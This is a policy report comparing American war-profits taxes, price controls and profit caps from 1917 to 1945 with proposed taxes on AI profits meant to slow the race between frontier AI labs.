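# Taking the profit out of dangerous technology: American war-profits controls, 1917 to 1945, as a model for slowing the frontier AI race

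## What "taking the profit out" means, and why it is proposed for AI

"Taking the profit out of war" was an American political slogan of the 1920s and 1930s. Its supporters wanted laws to stop companies and investors from growing rich on the next war, chiefly through special taxes on profits, fixed prices and limits on what arms contractors could keep. They worried that people who profit from a dangerous activity will push for more of it. Congress had taxed wartime profits heavily during the First World War. It argued about stronger measures for most of the next two decades and built a new set of controls during the Second World War.

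Some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence reason about AI companies in the same way. If companies hurry because the first to build a very powerful system expects a fortune, then taxing that fortune should give them less reason to hurry. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about the spring of 2023, makes this case. It describes profit as central to the race between AI companies and floats taxes on AI profits of 20 percent to 80 percent or more.

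Most designers of war-profits laws wanted to limit profits without slowing the production of guns, ships and aircraft. This makes the parallel with AI loose at an important point, because people who propose similar controls to slow AI want development to slow.

### Three aims under one slogan

Much of the anger about war profits came from the belief that it was unfair for anyone to get rich while others died. The gunmaker Colt's yearly net income rose from about $323,000 in 1911 to $5.8 million in 1917. The president of Bethlehem Steel, whose base salary before the war was $12,000, received a bonus of $1.5 million in 1917 alone. Brandes (1997) gives these figures in *Warhogs*, a history of American war profits, and argues that Americans have long seen such wealth as legal but not quite decent. Veterans felt the unfairness sharply, and their new organization, the American Legion, took up the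 slogan. President Warren Harding promised in his 1921 inaugural address that in any future war "not one penny of war profit" would go to a private person or company.

Officials shared this concern for practical reasons. Hensel and McClung were Navy procurement lawyers when they wrote *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War* during the Second World War. They argued that limits on munitions profits mainly protect morale, because soldiers and taxpayers lose heart when they see contractors prospering. They thought profit itself was a fairly small part of what the war cost the government.

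Treasuries also taxed war profits because they needed the money. *Excess Profit Taxes*, a survey for the International Monetary Fund (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022), concludes that revenue was historically the main motive for these taxes, even where governments said they meant to wipe out war profits. Britain's version supplied 32 percent of all government revenue in 1918. A treasury that relies on such a tax wants the profitable activity to continue.

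The remaining aim is to remove the motive for the dangerous activity. Harding came close to stating it in 1923, when he told an audience in Montana that if the nation drafted capital, industry and agriculture along with its soldiers, "there will be less of war." That is a much stronger claim than the one about fairness. It holds only if the people who stood to profit had real influence over whether the country fought, even though arms makers could not declare war themselves. The Legion, the slogan's main sponsor, also did not want a slower war effort once a war had begun. According to Brandes, it claimed that its plan would have shortened the First World War by six months and saved $10 billion if it had been in force beforehand.

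Only this last aim bears directly on an AI race. A tax could seem fair to everyone, or pay for a great deal of public spending, without slowing AI development. The revenue aim may even work against a slowdown. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* explains that a tax that sharply cuts the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. But the motive argument suits AI better than it suited war in one respect, because the company that expects the profit also sets the pace of its own research.

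### How an excess-profits tax works

An excess-profits tax applies only to the part of a company's profit above a normal return, at a much higher rate than the tax on ordinary profit. Suppose owners have put $100 into a company and the law sets the normal return at 8 percent. The first $8 of profit is exempt. If the company earns $30, the excess is $22. An 80 percent tax takes $17.60 of that, leaving the company $12.40 before any ordinary tax.

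Lawmakers have set the normal return either as a percentage of capital, as in the example, or as the company's own average profit in earlier baseline years. If the same company had averaged $20 before the war, its excess would be $10 and its tax $8. This second version, a war-profits tax, targets the profit the war added. It spares a company that was already very profitable, and a new company has no earlier profits to measure against.

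An ordinary profits tax has no such exemption, and the difference changes which investments are worth making. Suppose investors need 8 percent after tax. Under an ordinary tax at rate *t*, a project that owners finance with their own money must earn 8/(1 − *t*) percent before tax, or 10 percent when *t* is 20 percent, so projects earning 9 percent no longer go ahead. Under the excess-profits tax, each extra dollar of capital also raises the exempt amount, so a project earning exactly 8 percent owes nothing and remains worth doing. The very profitable project also remains worth doing, since its owners still keep 12.4 percent. Hebous and colleagues derive the general result that a well-designed tax of this kind leaves the decision about the last dollar of investment unchanged. Most economists consider this the tax's great merit, but it is the first serious objection to using the tax to slow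 AI.

The tax's effect on investment depends on its design. Without a loss offset, meaning a refund for losses or an adequate deduction from other years' profits, the tax cuts into normal returns and discourages investment. If the law sets the normal return too high, the tax encourages investment. Suppose the law exempts a 12 percent return while investors need only 8 percent. A company with plenty of excess profit can invest another $100, shelter $12 from the 80 percent rate and save $9.60 in tax, which is more than the $8 it pays for the use of the money. It comes out ahead even if the new equipment earns only enough to cover its upkeep. If that equipment is computing power for AI research, the tax would help speed up the research.

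A price control, by contrast, limits what a seller may charge, regardless of the seller's costs or profits. In 1897 Congress limited the average price of naval armor to $300 a ton, when the Navy had been paying between $574 and $671. The manufacturers refused to make armor at that price. Congress raised the limit to $400 when war with Spain broke out in 1898, but when it cut the limit back to $300 a year later, they refused again. Congress then gave up and let the Secretary of the Navy pay whatever he judged reasonable. Hensel and McClung, who recount the episode, call the attempt a complete failure, though it was the most effective control of its period at slowing the activity it covered.

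A profit cap requires a contractor to return any profit above a fixed percentage of a contract's price or cost. On a $100 contract that costs $80 to carry out, a cap of 10 percent of the price leaves the contractor $10 and returns $10 to the government. The cap applies to the contract, whereas an excess-profits tax is based on the whole company's profits and capital. A cap set as a percentage of cost also gives the contractor a reason to let costs rise.

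### Frontier labs, the race and the prize

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In this report, labs are racing when the profit from arriving first makes each go faster than it would under a rule that bound them all. A fast lab is not necessarily racing, since a company without rivals might also hurry in order to earn sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing labs with labs under a common rule. On its assumed inputs, three racing labs cover in 18 months a stretch of development that would take 69 months under the rule.

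The prize is what the winner gains beyond what every surviving competitor gets. If three labs would each earn $10 regardless of who wins, and the winner earns $40 in total, the prize is $30. There are reasons to expect a large prize in AI. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* points to economies of scale, the advantages of moving first, and the cost of training frontier models, which keeps newcomers out. In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, West (2026) linked the industry's debt-financed spending on data centers to a concentrated market and a perceived race among the leading firms, and called the outcome a race to the bottom.

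People inside the labs describe the race in similar terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, some of them senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The headline refers to a standard problem in game theory. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. Gan records a commercial version of this problem as an objection from within the industry, that a lab that slows its research may lose its lead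 to a rival.

On November 30, 2026, the heads of two labs went further. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how smart their systems may become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On the same day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit." A lab can also hold back a little on its own. Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

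These proposals would limit speed directly, by agreement or by rule, whereas a tax would leave every lab free to choose its speed but change what it gains by going fast. How much a tax would slow the race depends on how far money drives it, which the statements above do not settle. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build an atomic bomb, and warned Axios that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A profits tax would not address that fear. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development* acknowledges similar limits, noting that researchers would still want prestigious publications and that a tax in one country would not stop the race elsewhere. It also says the tax might deprive safety research of money, and suggests paying for that research out of the proceeds.

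There is also an objection from economics. The Tax Policy Center holds that a windfall profit tax would not discourage the use of AI. Hebous and colleagues define a windfall as a gain that nobody anticipated, so it cannot have motivated anyone. Profits from AI are different, because investors foresee them and labs spend heavily to win them. The neutrality result, under which a tax leaves investment unchanged, is harder to answer because it also covers expected profits. But it describes a company deciding on its own how much to invest. In a race, part of the spending buys a place ahead of a rival, and the reward for that place is the profit that the tax would take. Whether the tax weakens the race therefore depends largely on whether it also lowers the cost of hurrying by letting the lab deduct that spending.

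### From 1917 to 1945

The United States adopted its war-profits controls during the two world wars and debated the issue at length in between. By Hensel and McClung's count, Congress considered about 200 bills and resolutions on war profits in the interwar years. Fewer than a quarter received serious attention, and none that dealt with the whole problem became law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1917 | Congress passes a mild excess-profits tax in March and replaces it in October with one that reaches 60 percent. |
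| 1918 | A new revenue act, signed in February 1919, adds a war-profits tax of 80 percent. |
| 1921 | The excess-profits tax expires. |
| 1922 | The American Legion gets its first bill against war profits introduced. Congress takes no action. |
| 1930–1932 | The War Policies Commission, a joint body of Congress and the executive branch, holds hearings and recommends a 95 percent tax on wartime gains in income. |
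| 1934 | The Vinson-Trammell Act caps profit on new naval vessels at 10 percent of the contract price. The Senate authorizes Senator Gerald Nye's investigation of the munitions industry. |
| 1935–1938 | Congress debates several broad war-profits bills and enacts none. |
| 1940 | Congress brings back the excess-profits tax and suspends most of the profit caps. |
| 1942 | Congress authorizes renegotiation, the power to reopen war contracts and recover profit that the government judges excessive. |
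| 1945 | The Second World War ends. |

These measures can be compared with one another and with a tax on AI on four points: who paid, what the tax base was (profit, revenue, the price of a contract or something else), what normal return it was measured against, and whether the activity slowed. Under the armor law of 1897, a few manufacturers paid, the base was the price per ton, there was no normal return, and the activity stopped.

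The last question is much harder to answer for the world wars. The government taxed profits while placing enormous orders, and in the Second World War it could recover profits and press for production at the same time. Any rise in output may therefore have happened despite the tax. Better evidence is whether contractors refused work, held out for better terms or delayed building plants until the law changed.

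## The excess-profits taxes of the First World War

Between September 1916 and February 1919, Congress passed four special taxes on wartime profits. The first applied only to munitions makers, while the last covered most corporations, whatever they made.

### Munitions makers first

In 1916 the United States was still neutral, but its factories were supplying Britain and France. DuPont dominated the American military powder business. Its net profit averaged about $5.3 million a year in the three years before the war, then rose to $57.4 million in 1915 and $82.1 million in 1916, according to Brandes.

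The question of taxing munitions profits became part of a dispute over enlarging the U.S. armed forces. Claude Kitchin, who chaired the House committee that writes tax bills, opposed the build-up, and Brandes thinks he wanted the tax partly as revenge on its supporters. His committee proposed to tax gross sales, at 8 percent for gunpowder, 5 percent for cartridges and firearms, and 3 percent for copper. House and Senate negotiators changed this to a tax on profit, which Congress set at 12.5 percent of the entire net profit from selling American-made munitions, after deductions that included an allowance for writing off special-purpose plant. DuPont paid 90 percent of the money the tax raised.

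Brandes calls this the first American excess-profits tax, although it exempted no normal return, so a munitions maker owed the same rate in a poor year as in a very good one. The tax was also light. Even if all of DuPont's 1916 profit had been taxable, the company would have kept about $72 million, more than 13 times its pre-war average. Kitchin came closer than most later designers of such taxes to disliking the arms build-up itself, but a tax at this rate gave DuPont little reason to make less powder.

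### Two laws in 1917

On March 3, 1917, a month before the United States entered the war, Congress added an 8 percent tax on profit above a normal return, defined as $5,000 plus 8 percent of a company's capital. Hensel and McClung regard it mainly as a way to raise money. In October Congress replaced it with a much heavier tax and credited companies' earlier payments toward the new one.

The Senate Finance Committee argued for the heavier tax by citing tax returns that showed nearly $3 billion of corporate war profits. It expected its version of the bill to raise an additional $562 million from those profits, compared with $200 million under the House version.

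The result was the War Revenue Act of 1917, which covered partnerships and individuals in business as well as corporations. It measured profit against invested capital, roughly the money that owners had put into the business or left in it. The normal return was the percentage that the business had earned on its capital from 1911 to 1913, with a floor of 7 percent and a ceiling of 9 percent. Corporations could add $3,000 to that return. Hensel and McClung put the ceiling at 10 percent, but the figure in the act is 9. Even if a corporation had earned 25 percent before the war, any profit above 9 percent plus the $3,000 now counted as excess.

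The rate was 20 percent on profit between the normal return and 15 percent of invested capital. It rose to 25 percent on profit between 15 and 20 percent of capital, 35 percent on profit between 20 and 25 percent, and 45 percent on profit between 25 and 33 percent. The rate on profit above 33 percent of capital was 60 percent.

A hypothetical company has $100 million of invested capital both before and during the war. Its profit averaged $8 million before the war and reaches $40 million in 1917. Its normal return is therefore 8 percent, or $8 million, ignoring the $3,000 deduction. It owes $1.4 million on the profit between $8 million and $15 million, and $1.25 million, $1.75 million and $3.6 million on the next three slices. The last $7 million, taxed at 60 percent, adds $4.2 million. The total is $12.2 million, which is 38 percent of the excess and less than a third of the whole profit,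 despite the top rate of 60 percent.

### One company under the 1918 act

President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress in May 1918 for a new tax to curb profiteering. The Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission then documented high profits in many industries. Congress did not finish the law until February 1919, three months after the armistice, but applied it to profits earned in 1918.

The new act covered only corporations. Each had to work out two taxes and pay the larger:

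- **The excess-profits tax** exempted 8 percent of invested capital plus $3,000. The rate was 30 percent on profit from there up to 20 percent of capital, and 65 percent on anything higher.
- **The war-profits tax** took 80 percent of profit above the company's average for 1911 to 1913, again with $3,000 exempt. The average went up or down by 10 percent of any change in the company's capital since those years. If the result was less than 10 percent of current capital, the company could exempt 10 percent of its capital instead.

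The act presents the second tax as a third bracket of the first. The National Bank of Commerce in New York's *Federal Revenue Act of 1918* (1919), a guide for business customers, explains that this was "only a device for applying an alternative tax under another name." If the example company earned the same $40 million in 1918, its bill would look like this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| **War-profits tax** | |
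| Exempt: 10 percent of capital plus $3,000 | $10,003,000 |
| 80 percent of the remaining $29,997,000 | $23,997,600 |
| **Excess-profits tax** | |
| Exempt: 8 percent of capital plus $3,000 | $8,003,000 |
| 30 percent of the next $11,997,000 | $3,599,100 |
| 65 percent of the last $20,000,000 | $13,000,000 |
| Total | $16,599,100 |
| **Larger of the two** | $23,997,600 |
| Ordinary tax: 12 percent of remaining profit above $2,000 | $1,920,048 |
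| **Total tax** | $25,917,648 |
| **Profit left** | $14,082,352 |

The company's exemption is 10 percent of its capital, because that is more than its pre-war average profit of $8 million. The larger exemption saves it $1.6 million in war-profits tax. In all, it pays about 65 percent of its profit in tax. A smaller company in the bank's guide, whose profit was 25 percent of its capital rather than 40 percent, paid 53 percent.

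Even at a rate of 80 percent, the example company kept $14.1 million after tax. It had averaged $8 million a year before tax in peacetime, so its owners were about $6 million a year better off than before the war.

The excess-profits tax was meant for companies that had already been very profitable before the war. If this company's prewar profits had averaged $30 million, the war-profits tax would have taken only about $8 million, and the company would have owed the $16.6 million excess-profits tax instead.

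For 1919 and later years Congress dropped the war-profits tax and cut the excess-profits rates to 20 and 40 percent. It kept the 1918 rates for profits on government contracts signed between April 6, 1917, and November 11, 1918, so a contractor could not escape them by finishing the work later. Under the successive laws, the special tax on the same $40 million of profit would have been:

| Law | Normal return | Rate above it | Special tax |
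|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions tax, 1916 | None | 12.5 percent | $5.0 million, if all the profit came from munitions |
| March 1917 | 8 percent of capital | 8 percent | $2.6 million |
| October 1917 | Pre-war rate of return, between 7 and 9 percent of capital | 20 to 60 percent | $12.2 million |
| 1918 act, for 1918 | 10 percent of capital, or adjusted pre-war profit if higher | 80 percent | $24.0 million |
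| 1918 act, from 1919 | 8 percent of capital | 20 to 40 percent | $10.4 million |

### What counted as capital

A company's tax depended heavily on the figure for its invested capital. For the example company in 1918, each additional $1 million of recognized capital raised the exemption by $100,000 and cut the war-profits tax by $80,000.

The 1918 act counted as invested capital the cash shareholders had paid in, the property they had exchanged for shares, and the profits the company had kept in earlier years. It left out borrowed money and the current year's profits. The act valued property at what it was worth when the company acquired it, less depreciation, so an old factory might count for a small part of its replacement cost. Patents, goodwill and other intangible property counted only if shareholders had exchanged them for shares, and then only up to 25 percent of the face value of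 the company's stock. Frontier labs would raise the same difficulty because much of their value is in models and know-how.

These rules treated similar companies very differently. Congress generally refused to recognize upward revaluations made after March 3, 1917, and Hensel and McClung say that companies which had revalued or reorganized before then gained an enormous advantage. Looking back in 1940, Time reported that firms of the same size in the same business had paid widely differing rates on the same profit. Small, fast-growing companies often fell into higher brackets than large, established ones because their profits were high relative to their capital.

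An older company's invested capital could be almost impossible to establish. The Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company and the government took until 1931 to settle the company's tax for 1917. The Bureau of Internal Revenue never determined the company's invested capital, and instead based its exemption on the average for comparable companies, as the law allowed. Hensel and McClung take the case from the Nye Committee, the Senate's investigation of the munitions industry in the 1930s. It was an extreme case, but according to *Time*, disputes over the 1918 act overwhelmed the tax authorities for a decade, and refunds eventually came to around $1 billion.

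Because the exemption grew with capital, the law also rewarded new investment. If the example company's owners put in another $1 million in 1918, they saved about $70,000 in tax, net of a small rise in ordinary tax, or 7 percent of the investment. At the 1919 rates the saving was still about 5 percent.

### How much the taxes took

According to Hensel and McClung, the taxes raised an average of almost $2 billion a year for 1917 to 1919, more than a quarter of the government's ordinary receipts and more than any other source except borrowing. The taxes may also have hurt the Democrats politically. William McAdoo, Treasury Secretary during the war, later blamed the unpopularity of the tax bill for his party's loss of Congress in 1918, according to *Time*.

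Estimates differ on how much of the war's extra profit the government captured. Arthur Ballantine, later an Assistant Secretary of the Treasury, estimated that taxes took about 70 percent of the rise in average profits above pre-war levels. The Nye Committee challenged his figures and arrived at 44 percent. Hensel and McClung report both numbers without choosing between them.

The worked example suggests one reason such estimates could differ. In 1918 the special and ordinary taxes together would have taken 81 percent of the company's $32 million increase. The special tax of October 1917 would have taken only 38 percent of it. Any average for the war therefore depends on which years and companies it includes.

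Companies kept 30 cents of each additional dollar of profit that the war brought by the Treasury's figure, or 56 cents by the committee's. Hensel and McClung conclude that either way, companies had a wide margin for higher profits. The taxes therefore did not remove the financial motive for war, since a company that expected to lose 70 percent of its gains would still have profited. Bernard Baruch, who had run the War Industries Board, the agency that directed industry during the war, complained that taking less than the whole excess also fed inflation.

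### Why a high rate invites waste

A company pays tax on what is left after its expenses. At a rate of 80 percent, an extra dollar of deductible spending lowers the tax by 80 cents, so the owners bear only 20 cents of it. With the 12 percent ordinary tax included, the owners of the example company bore 17.6 cents in 1918.

That alone need not lead to waste. If a dollar of spending brings in a dollar of profit taxed at the same rate, the owners keep only 17.6 cents of that too, so they have no more reason to spend than before. The incentive to waste arises when the benefit is not taxed at that rate. Managers might, for example, spend the money on comfortable offices or on something that will pay off after the rate has fallen.

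The fall in rates between 1918 and 1919 shows how strong this second incentive could be. From 1919 the example company would have kept 54 cents of an extra dollar of profit. If its managers had foreseen both rates and spent a dollar on advertising in 1918, it would have cost the owners 17.6 cents after tax. The owners would have broken even if the advertising brought in about 33 cents of extra profit the following year, even though the company would have lost two-thirds of the dollar before tax.

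A temporary tax on AI profits could have the same effect if labs could deduct research costs immediately. They would have an incentive to do more research while the rate was high and sell the results after it fell. A permanent tax at a constant rate would not create this incentive.

Carter Glass, McAdoo's successor at the Treasury, criticized the excess-profits tax in his annual report for 1919. His first objection was that it encouraged wasteful spending. He also wrote that it "puts a premium on overcapitalization and a penalty on brains, energy and enterprise," and that it discouraged new ventures and protected old monopolies. Douglas quotes the passage with approval in *Excess Profits Taxation and the Taxpayer*. He wrote during the Second World War as an adviser to the National Association of Manufacturers, which had campaigned against the tax, but Glass belonged to the administration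 that had introduced it.

Glass exempted the war-profits tax from his criticism. McAdoo had made a similar distinction in 1918, when he told Congress that an excess-profits tax rested on an indefensible wish to bring all profits down to one level relative to capital. The distinction helps defend the war-profits tax against the charge that it penalized efficient companies. It doesn't help against the charge that it encouraged waste, because that depends on the rate, and the war-profits tax had the higher rate.

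The 1918 act gives some support to the charge about new ventures. It allowed companies to offset only losses made in roughly the first year after the war. A company could deduct such a loss from the previous year's profit, reclaim the tax, and carry any remainder forward one year. This was generous to an established company that had paid 80 percent in 1918, but a new company had no earlier profit on which to reclaim tax and still faced the full rates if it succeeded.

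It is hard to tell how much waste the tax caused, because wartime contracts also encouraged waste. In 1917 the Army and Navy bought heavily under contracts that reimbursed a supplier's costs and added a percentage of those costs as profit, so higher costs meant higher profit.

### The defense of the tax and its repeal

The tax's defenders mostly argued that the alternatives were worse. Robert Haig, an economist at Columbia University, called it just and potentially practical if Congress simplified it. He preferred it to higher income taxes or a national sales tax and advised the government to keep "skimming the richer crocks of milk." *The Republican Roots of New Deal Tax Policy* (Thorndike, 2003) describes both Haig's position and Kitchin's more ambitious case. Kitchin wanted to make the tax permanent because it would shift the burden to people and corporations whose wealth he thought threatened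 American society.

T. S. Adams of Yale, one of the tax's original champions, chaired the Treasury's Advisory Tax Board. He told a conference in 1919 that people who had studied the tax in thousands of cases would hesitate to judge it. He called it "wonderfully productive" and thought it better than borrowing the same amount, but he did not think it worth preserving for its own sake. A year later he called for its repeal. Thorndike writes that by then Adams considered the tax burdensome, complicated and unfair, and that officials had found it hard to administer.

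None of these arguments directly addresses the charge of waste. Since every tax does some damage, Haig's comparison is still a fair reply for someone who mainly needs revenue, but it is less useful to someone who wants the tax to change what companies do.

By 1920 revenue from the excess-profits tax was falling along with profits, and leaders of both parties wanted lower taxes. Business groups campaigned hard for repeal. In 1921 Congress repealed the tax at the request of Andrew Mellon, the new Treasury Secretary, and raised the ordinary tax on corporations to replace some of the revenue.

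### Did the tax slow production?

In 1920 the National Association of Manufacturers objected that the excess-profits tax "discourages production" and keeps companies from accumulating capital for expansion. Its list of objections, which Douglas reprints, contains no figures. Hensel and McClung criticize the tax for its administrative burden and for missing a large share of war profits, among other failings, but they do not mention slower production as one of them. They write that companies apparently paid the tax during the war without much complaint or hardship.

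Neither work measures what output or investment would have been without the tax, so the evidence is indirect. Shipbuilders did refuse to bid at fixed prices for battle cruisers in 1917, but their reason was that labor and material costs were rising too fast to predict. Once the Navy offered to cover their costs and add a profit, the major yards all bid.

DuPont had driven an even harder bargain with Britain earlier in the war, before any American profits tax existed. Fearing that an early peace would leave it with useless factories, it charged $1 a pound for powder that it could have sold profitably at 50 cents, so that a single contract would pay for the new plant. It also demanded the construction money in advance. These companies were worried about losing money, and a tax on their gains seems to have mattered less to them as long as the customer carried the risk.

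Because of their timing, the laws also provide little evidence of how companies would respond to an 80 percent rate if they knew it in advance. Congress passed the October 1917 act three-quarters of the way through the year it taxed, and the 1918 act after its first tax year had ended. A company deciding in early 1918 whether to build a plant could not have known that the rate would be 80 percent. After Wilson's message in May, it could expect a heavier tax but could not know how heavy. Outside wartime government contracts, the 80 percent rate applied only to the year that had already ended.

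The government could also compel a factory to fill an order, and it backed many of its price agreements with the threat of seizure. The War Industries Board set the prices of raw materials high enough to keep even inefficient producers running. Efficient producers earned very large profits at those prices, and the board relied on the tax to recover much of the money.

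## The War Policies Commission and Baruch's price freeze

The excess-profits tax expired in 1921, and Congress put nothing in its place for the next war. The American Legion campaigned against war profits because many of its members felt cheated, according to Tobin and Bidwell's *Mobilizing Civilian America* (1940). Soldiers who never went overseas had often worked for a dollar a day beside civilians making ten dollars or more. After the armistice, veterans hunted for jobs while newly rich contractors spent freely.

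### From a veterans' campaign to a commission

In 1922 the Legion's convention endorsed a bill to draft all able-bodied men whatever their occupation, put industry under government control in wartime, and stabilize prices and wages. The measure reached Congress that December as the Capper-Johnson bill. On the same day Representative John McSwain of South Carolina, a Legion member, introduced a resolution to create a commission that would investigate war profits and recommend laws. Neither passed, although Presidents Harding and Coolidge backed the Legion and both parties promised in 1924 to control war profits.

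The Legion gradually changed its reasons for wanting a universal draft. In 1924 it argued that the draft would "help insure our country against war." A few years later it presented the draft as a way to mobilize quickly once war came. In 1927 it also stopped demanding an immediate law and asked Congress for an investigation instead.

A scandal in 1929 helped its case. William Shearer, a lobbyist for three large shipbuilders, sued for back pay and claimed that they had paid him $25,000 to wreck the 1927 naval disarmament conference in Geneva. The companies replied that they had sent him only to observe, and settled for $37,500 on condition that the amount stay secret. Brandes concludes that nobody has established what Shearer's instructions were. The scandal still gave peace groups a vivid example for their argument that arms companies obstructed disarmament.

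Congress finally passed a version of McSwain's resolution, and President Herbert Hoover approved it on June 27, 1930, a few months before the congressional elections. The resolution created the War Policies Commission to consider a constitutional amendment on taking private property for public use in wartime, and to study "methods of equalizing the burdens and to remove the profits of war" and general wartime policy. Organized labor won a proviso that barred the commission from considering the conscription of labor.

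Tobin and Bidwell list fourteen members of the commission: Secretary of War Patrick Hurley, who chaired it, five other Cabinet officers, four senators and four representatives, including McSwain. Brandes counts eighteen, some of them from outside the government, and says six belonged to the Legion. Major Dwight Eisenhower, the future president, was the commission's chief military aide.

At the first meeting, on March 5, 1931, the chairman said that the commission wanted the economic burdens of war to fall equally on all citizens. It would also ask why some people had made extraordinary profits in every past war, according to the Hawera Star's *Burdens of Next War* (1931). About sixty witnesses testified that spring, including wartime officials, Army and Navy planners, veterans and peace campaigners.

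### How the price freeze would work

Bernard Baruch, who had led the War Industries Board in 1918, proposed that the President freeze all prices by proclamation when war broke out. Prices on a set date, including wages and rents, would become the maximum anyone could charge. A board would then adjust individual prices that proved unfair or unworkable. Time's *War Without Profit (Cont'd)* reports that no other proposal attracted more attention at the hearings.

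The date of the freeze mattered. In *Taking the Profit Out of War*, an Atlantic Monthly article from the mid-1920s, Baruch recalled that prices were at their peak when the United States entered the war in 1917. The government later fixed steel and copper prices far below the market level. A freeze on the day Congress declared war would have locked in the higher prices, unless the President had used prices from an earlier date or the board had made cuts.

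A price freeze can leave buyers wanting more than sellers can supply, so Baruch also wanted the government to allocate scarce materials by priority, as the War Industries Board had done. The board gave each munitions order a rating, and a factory had to fill orders rated A before those rated B. In industries with fixed prices, the government also decided which civilian customers got what the military did not need.

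Baruch's article describes how far this control might have gone. By the armistice the board was planning to limit shoes to a few standard grades, with the grade stamped on each shoe and a fixed price for each grade. Only retailers with a government card in the window would have been allowed to sell them. A manufacturer who ignored the rules would have lost access to labor, money, raw materials and transport. The plan was due to take effect in July 1919, but the war ended first.

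A priority system can break down if officials give out high ratings too freely. In the Second World War they tended to give every project the top rating, because nobody wanted to be blamed for delaying something important. Contractors then passed their high ratings on to subcontractors. An economic historian writing for VoxEU calls the result "priorities inflation." The government created even higher ratings, then abandoned the system and rationed scarce materials directly.

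Priorities were the part of Baruch's plan that most directly determined what factories made. He wanted to use them to speed up war production, but a government could also slow an activity by putting it at the bottom of the priority list. It could limit the supply of computer chips to frontier AI labs this way, however much profit the labs expected to make.

The freeze alone would not have removed war profits. Suppose a factory makes a million shells a year at $80 each and sells them for $100 each, for a profit of $20 million. If war orders triple its output while its price and cost per shell stay the same, its profit rises to $60 million. Baruch's plan therefore kept a tax to recover profits that remained after the freeze.

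### Does an excess-profits tax raise prices?

Baruch told the commission that an excess-profits tax "standing alone" was "fatally defective because it aggravates inflation." One of his reasons was that the government collects the tax only after it has paid the higher price. By then the increase has also raised costs for other companies, which charge more in turn. And unless the tax takes the whole excess, a seller still gains by raising its price.

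The shell factory shows why the timing matters. Suppose wartime inflation raises its cost per shell from $80 to $120 and its price from $100 to $150. The government pays $50 more for each shell, but the factory's profit rises by only $10. An 80 percent tax on the added profit recovers $8, and even a 100 percent tax would recover only $10. The other $40 has gone to workers and suppliers. Some suppliers may owe the tax on their own profits, but the tax cannot recover what went to higher wages or other costs.

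The claim that the tax makes inflation worse is harder to defend. If a seller is already charging the price that brings it the most profit, a tax on a fixed share of that profit gives it no reason to raise or lower the price, because the same price still leaves it with the most profit after tax.

In wartime, a tax on profits can lead contractors to raise their prices. A contractor might be able to charge the government much more than it does, because the government needs the goods and will pay almost any price. If the contractor wants to keep an extra $10 after tax, it needs $10 of extra profit with no tax but $50 at a rate of 80 percent, so it may raise its price by more. High rates can also encourage waste, which raises costs.

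But the tax also takes money that companies and their owners might otherwise spend, and it raises revenue that the government would otherwise have to borrow or find from other taxes. According to the VoxEU column, the Federal Reserve bought large amounts of government debt during the First World War to keep interest rates from rising, which increased the money supply. Inflation exceeded 20 percent in 1917. The excess-profits taxes probably reduced inflation overall, even if they encouraged some contractors to charge more.

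Baruch was right that a tax could not replace price control, but he exaggerated the harm a tax did. A price freeze works better alongside heavy taxation, because on its own it leaves people and companies with more money than there are goods to buy.

He also opposed fixing only a few prices, which he thought was confiscatory, of little use against inflation and harder than a general freeze. Figures from 1941, when Congress was debating price control again, give him some support on inflation. Time's *Inflation Voice of Experience* reported that while a committee argued over the bill, an index of twelve controlled prices fell by 2.4 points and the index of uncontrolled prices rose from 154.9 to 168, or more than 8 percent. Partial control apparently held down the prices it covered but did little to stop others from rising. These figures don't show whether a general freeze would have been easier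 to run.

### The generals, La Guardia and the peace groups

The most prominent critics of the freeze included Newton Baker, Secretary of War during the First World War, and General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's chief of staff. In May 1931 MacArthur presented the Army's own plan for organizing industry in wartime, which it had never before made public.

The Army accepted that a major war would require price control but did not want to freeze every price. It wanted officials to negotiate the prices of basic raw materials with sellers, who could expect "a reasonable profit based on costs." MacArthur said that "good will and cordial acquiescence" would make the controls work. He told the commission that "the objective of any warring nation is victory, immediate and complete," and warned against letting the effort to equalize burdens and remove profits interfere with it.

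Baruch had taken part in such negotiations. He compared "price-fixing by agreement" to calling drafted men "mass volunteers," and said that the government could not have got everyone to comply without the threat of force. His experience is a warning to AI labs that propose to limit their speed by agreement, because a lab that expects to gain from breaking the limit may not keep to it out of good will alone.

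The Army's planners disagreed about how to restrain wartime demand. General George Van Horn Moseley, who led the work, preferred taxes, while General Hugh Johnson, a former aide to Baruch, preferred fixed prices. Brandes thinks the Army paid little attention to profiteering. The officers assumed that efficient purchasing would leave few opportunities for it and that publicity would shame anyone who tried. They also offered a reasonable profit based on costs, which risked repeating the waste of the cost-based contracts of 1917.

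Fiorello La Guardia, a Republican congressman from New York who had been an airman in the war, wanted to go much further. He proposed a constitutional amendment that would let the government nationalize all industry in wartime, ration the whole civilian population and conscript everyone "from Texas Guinan to J. P. Morgan," that is, from a nightclub hostess to the country's best-known banker. The government would take ships, railroads and everything else without compensation, and return them after the war without paying for damage. La Guardia admitted that any system would leave inequalities, but he expected enormous civilian casualties in the next war and thought industry and finance should take losses too.

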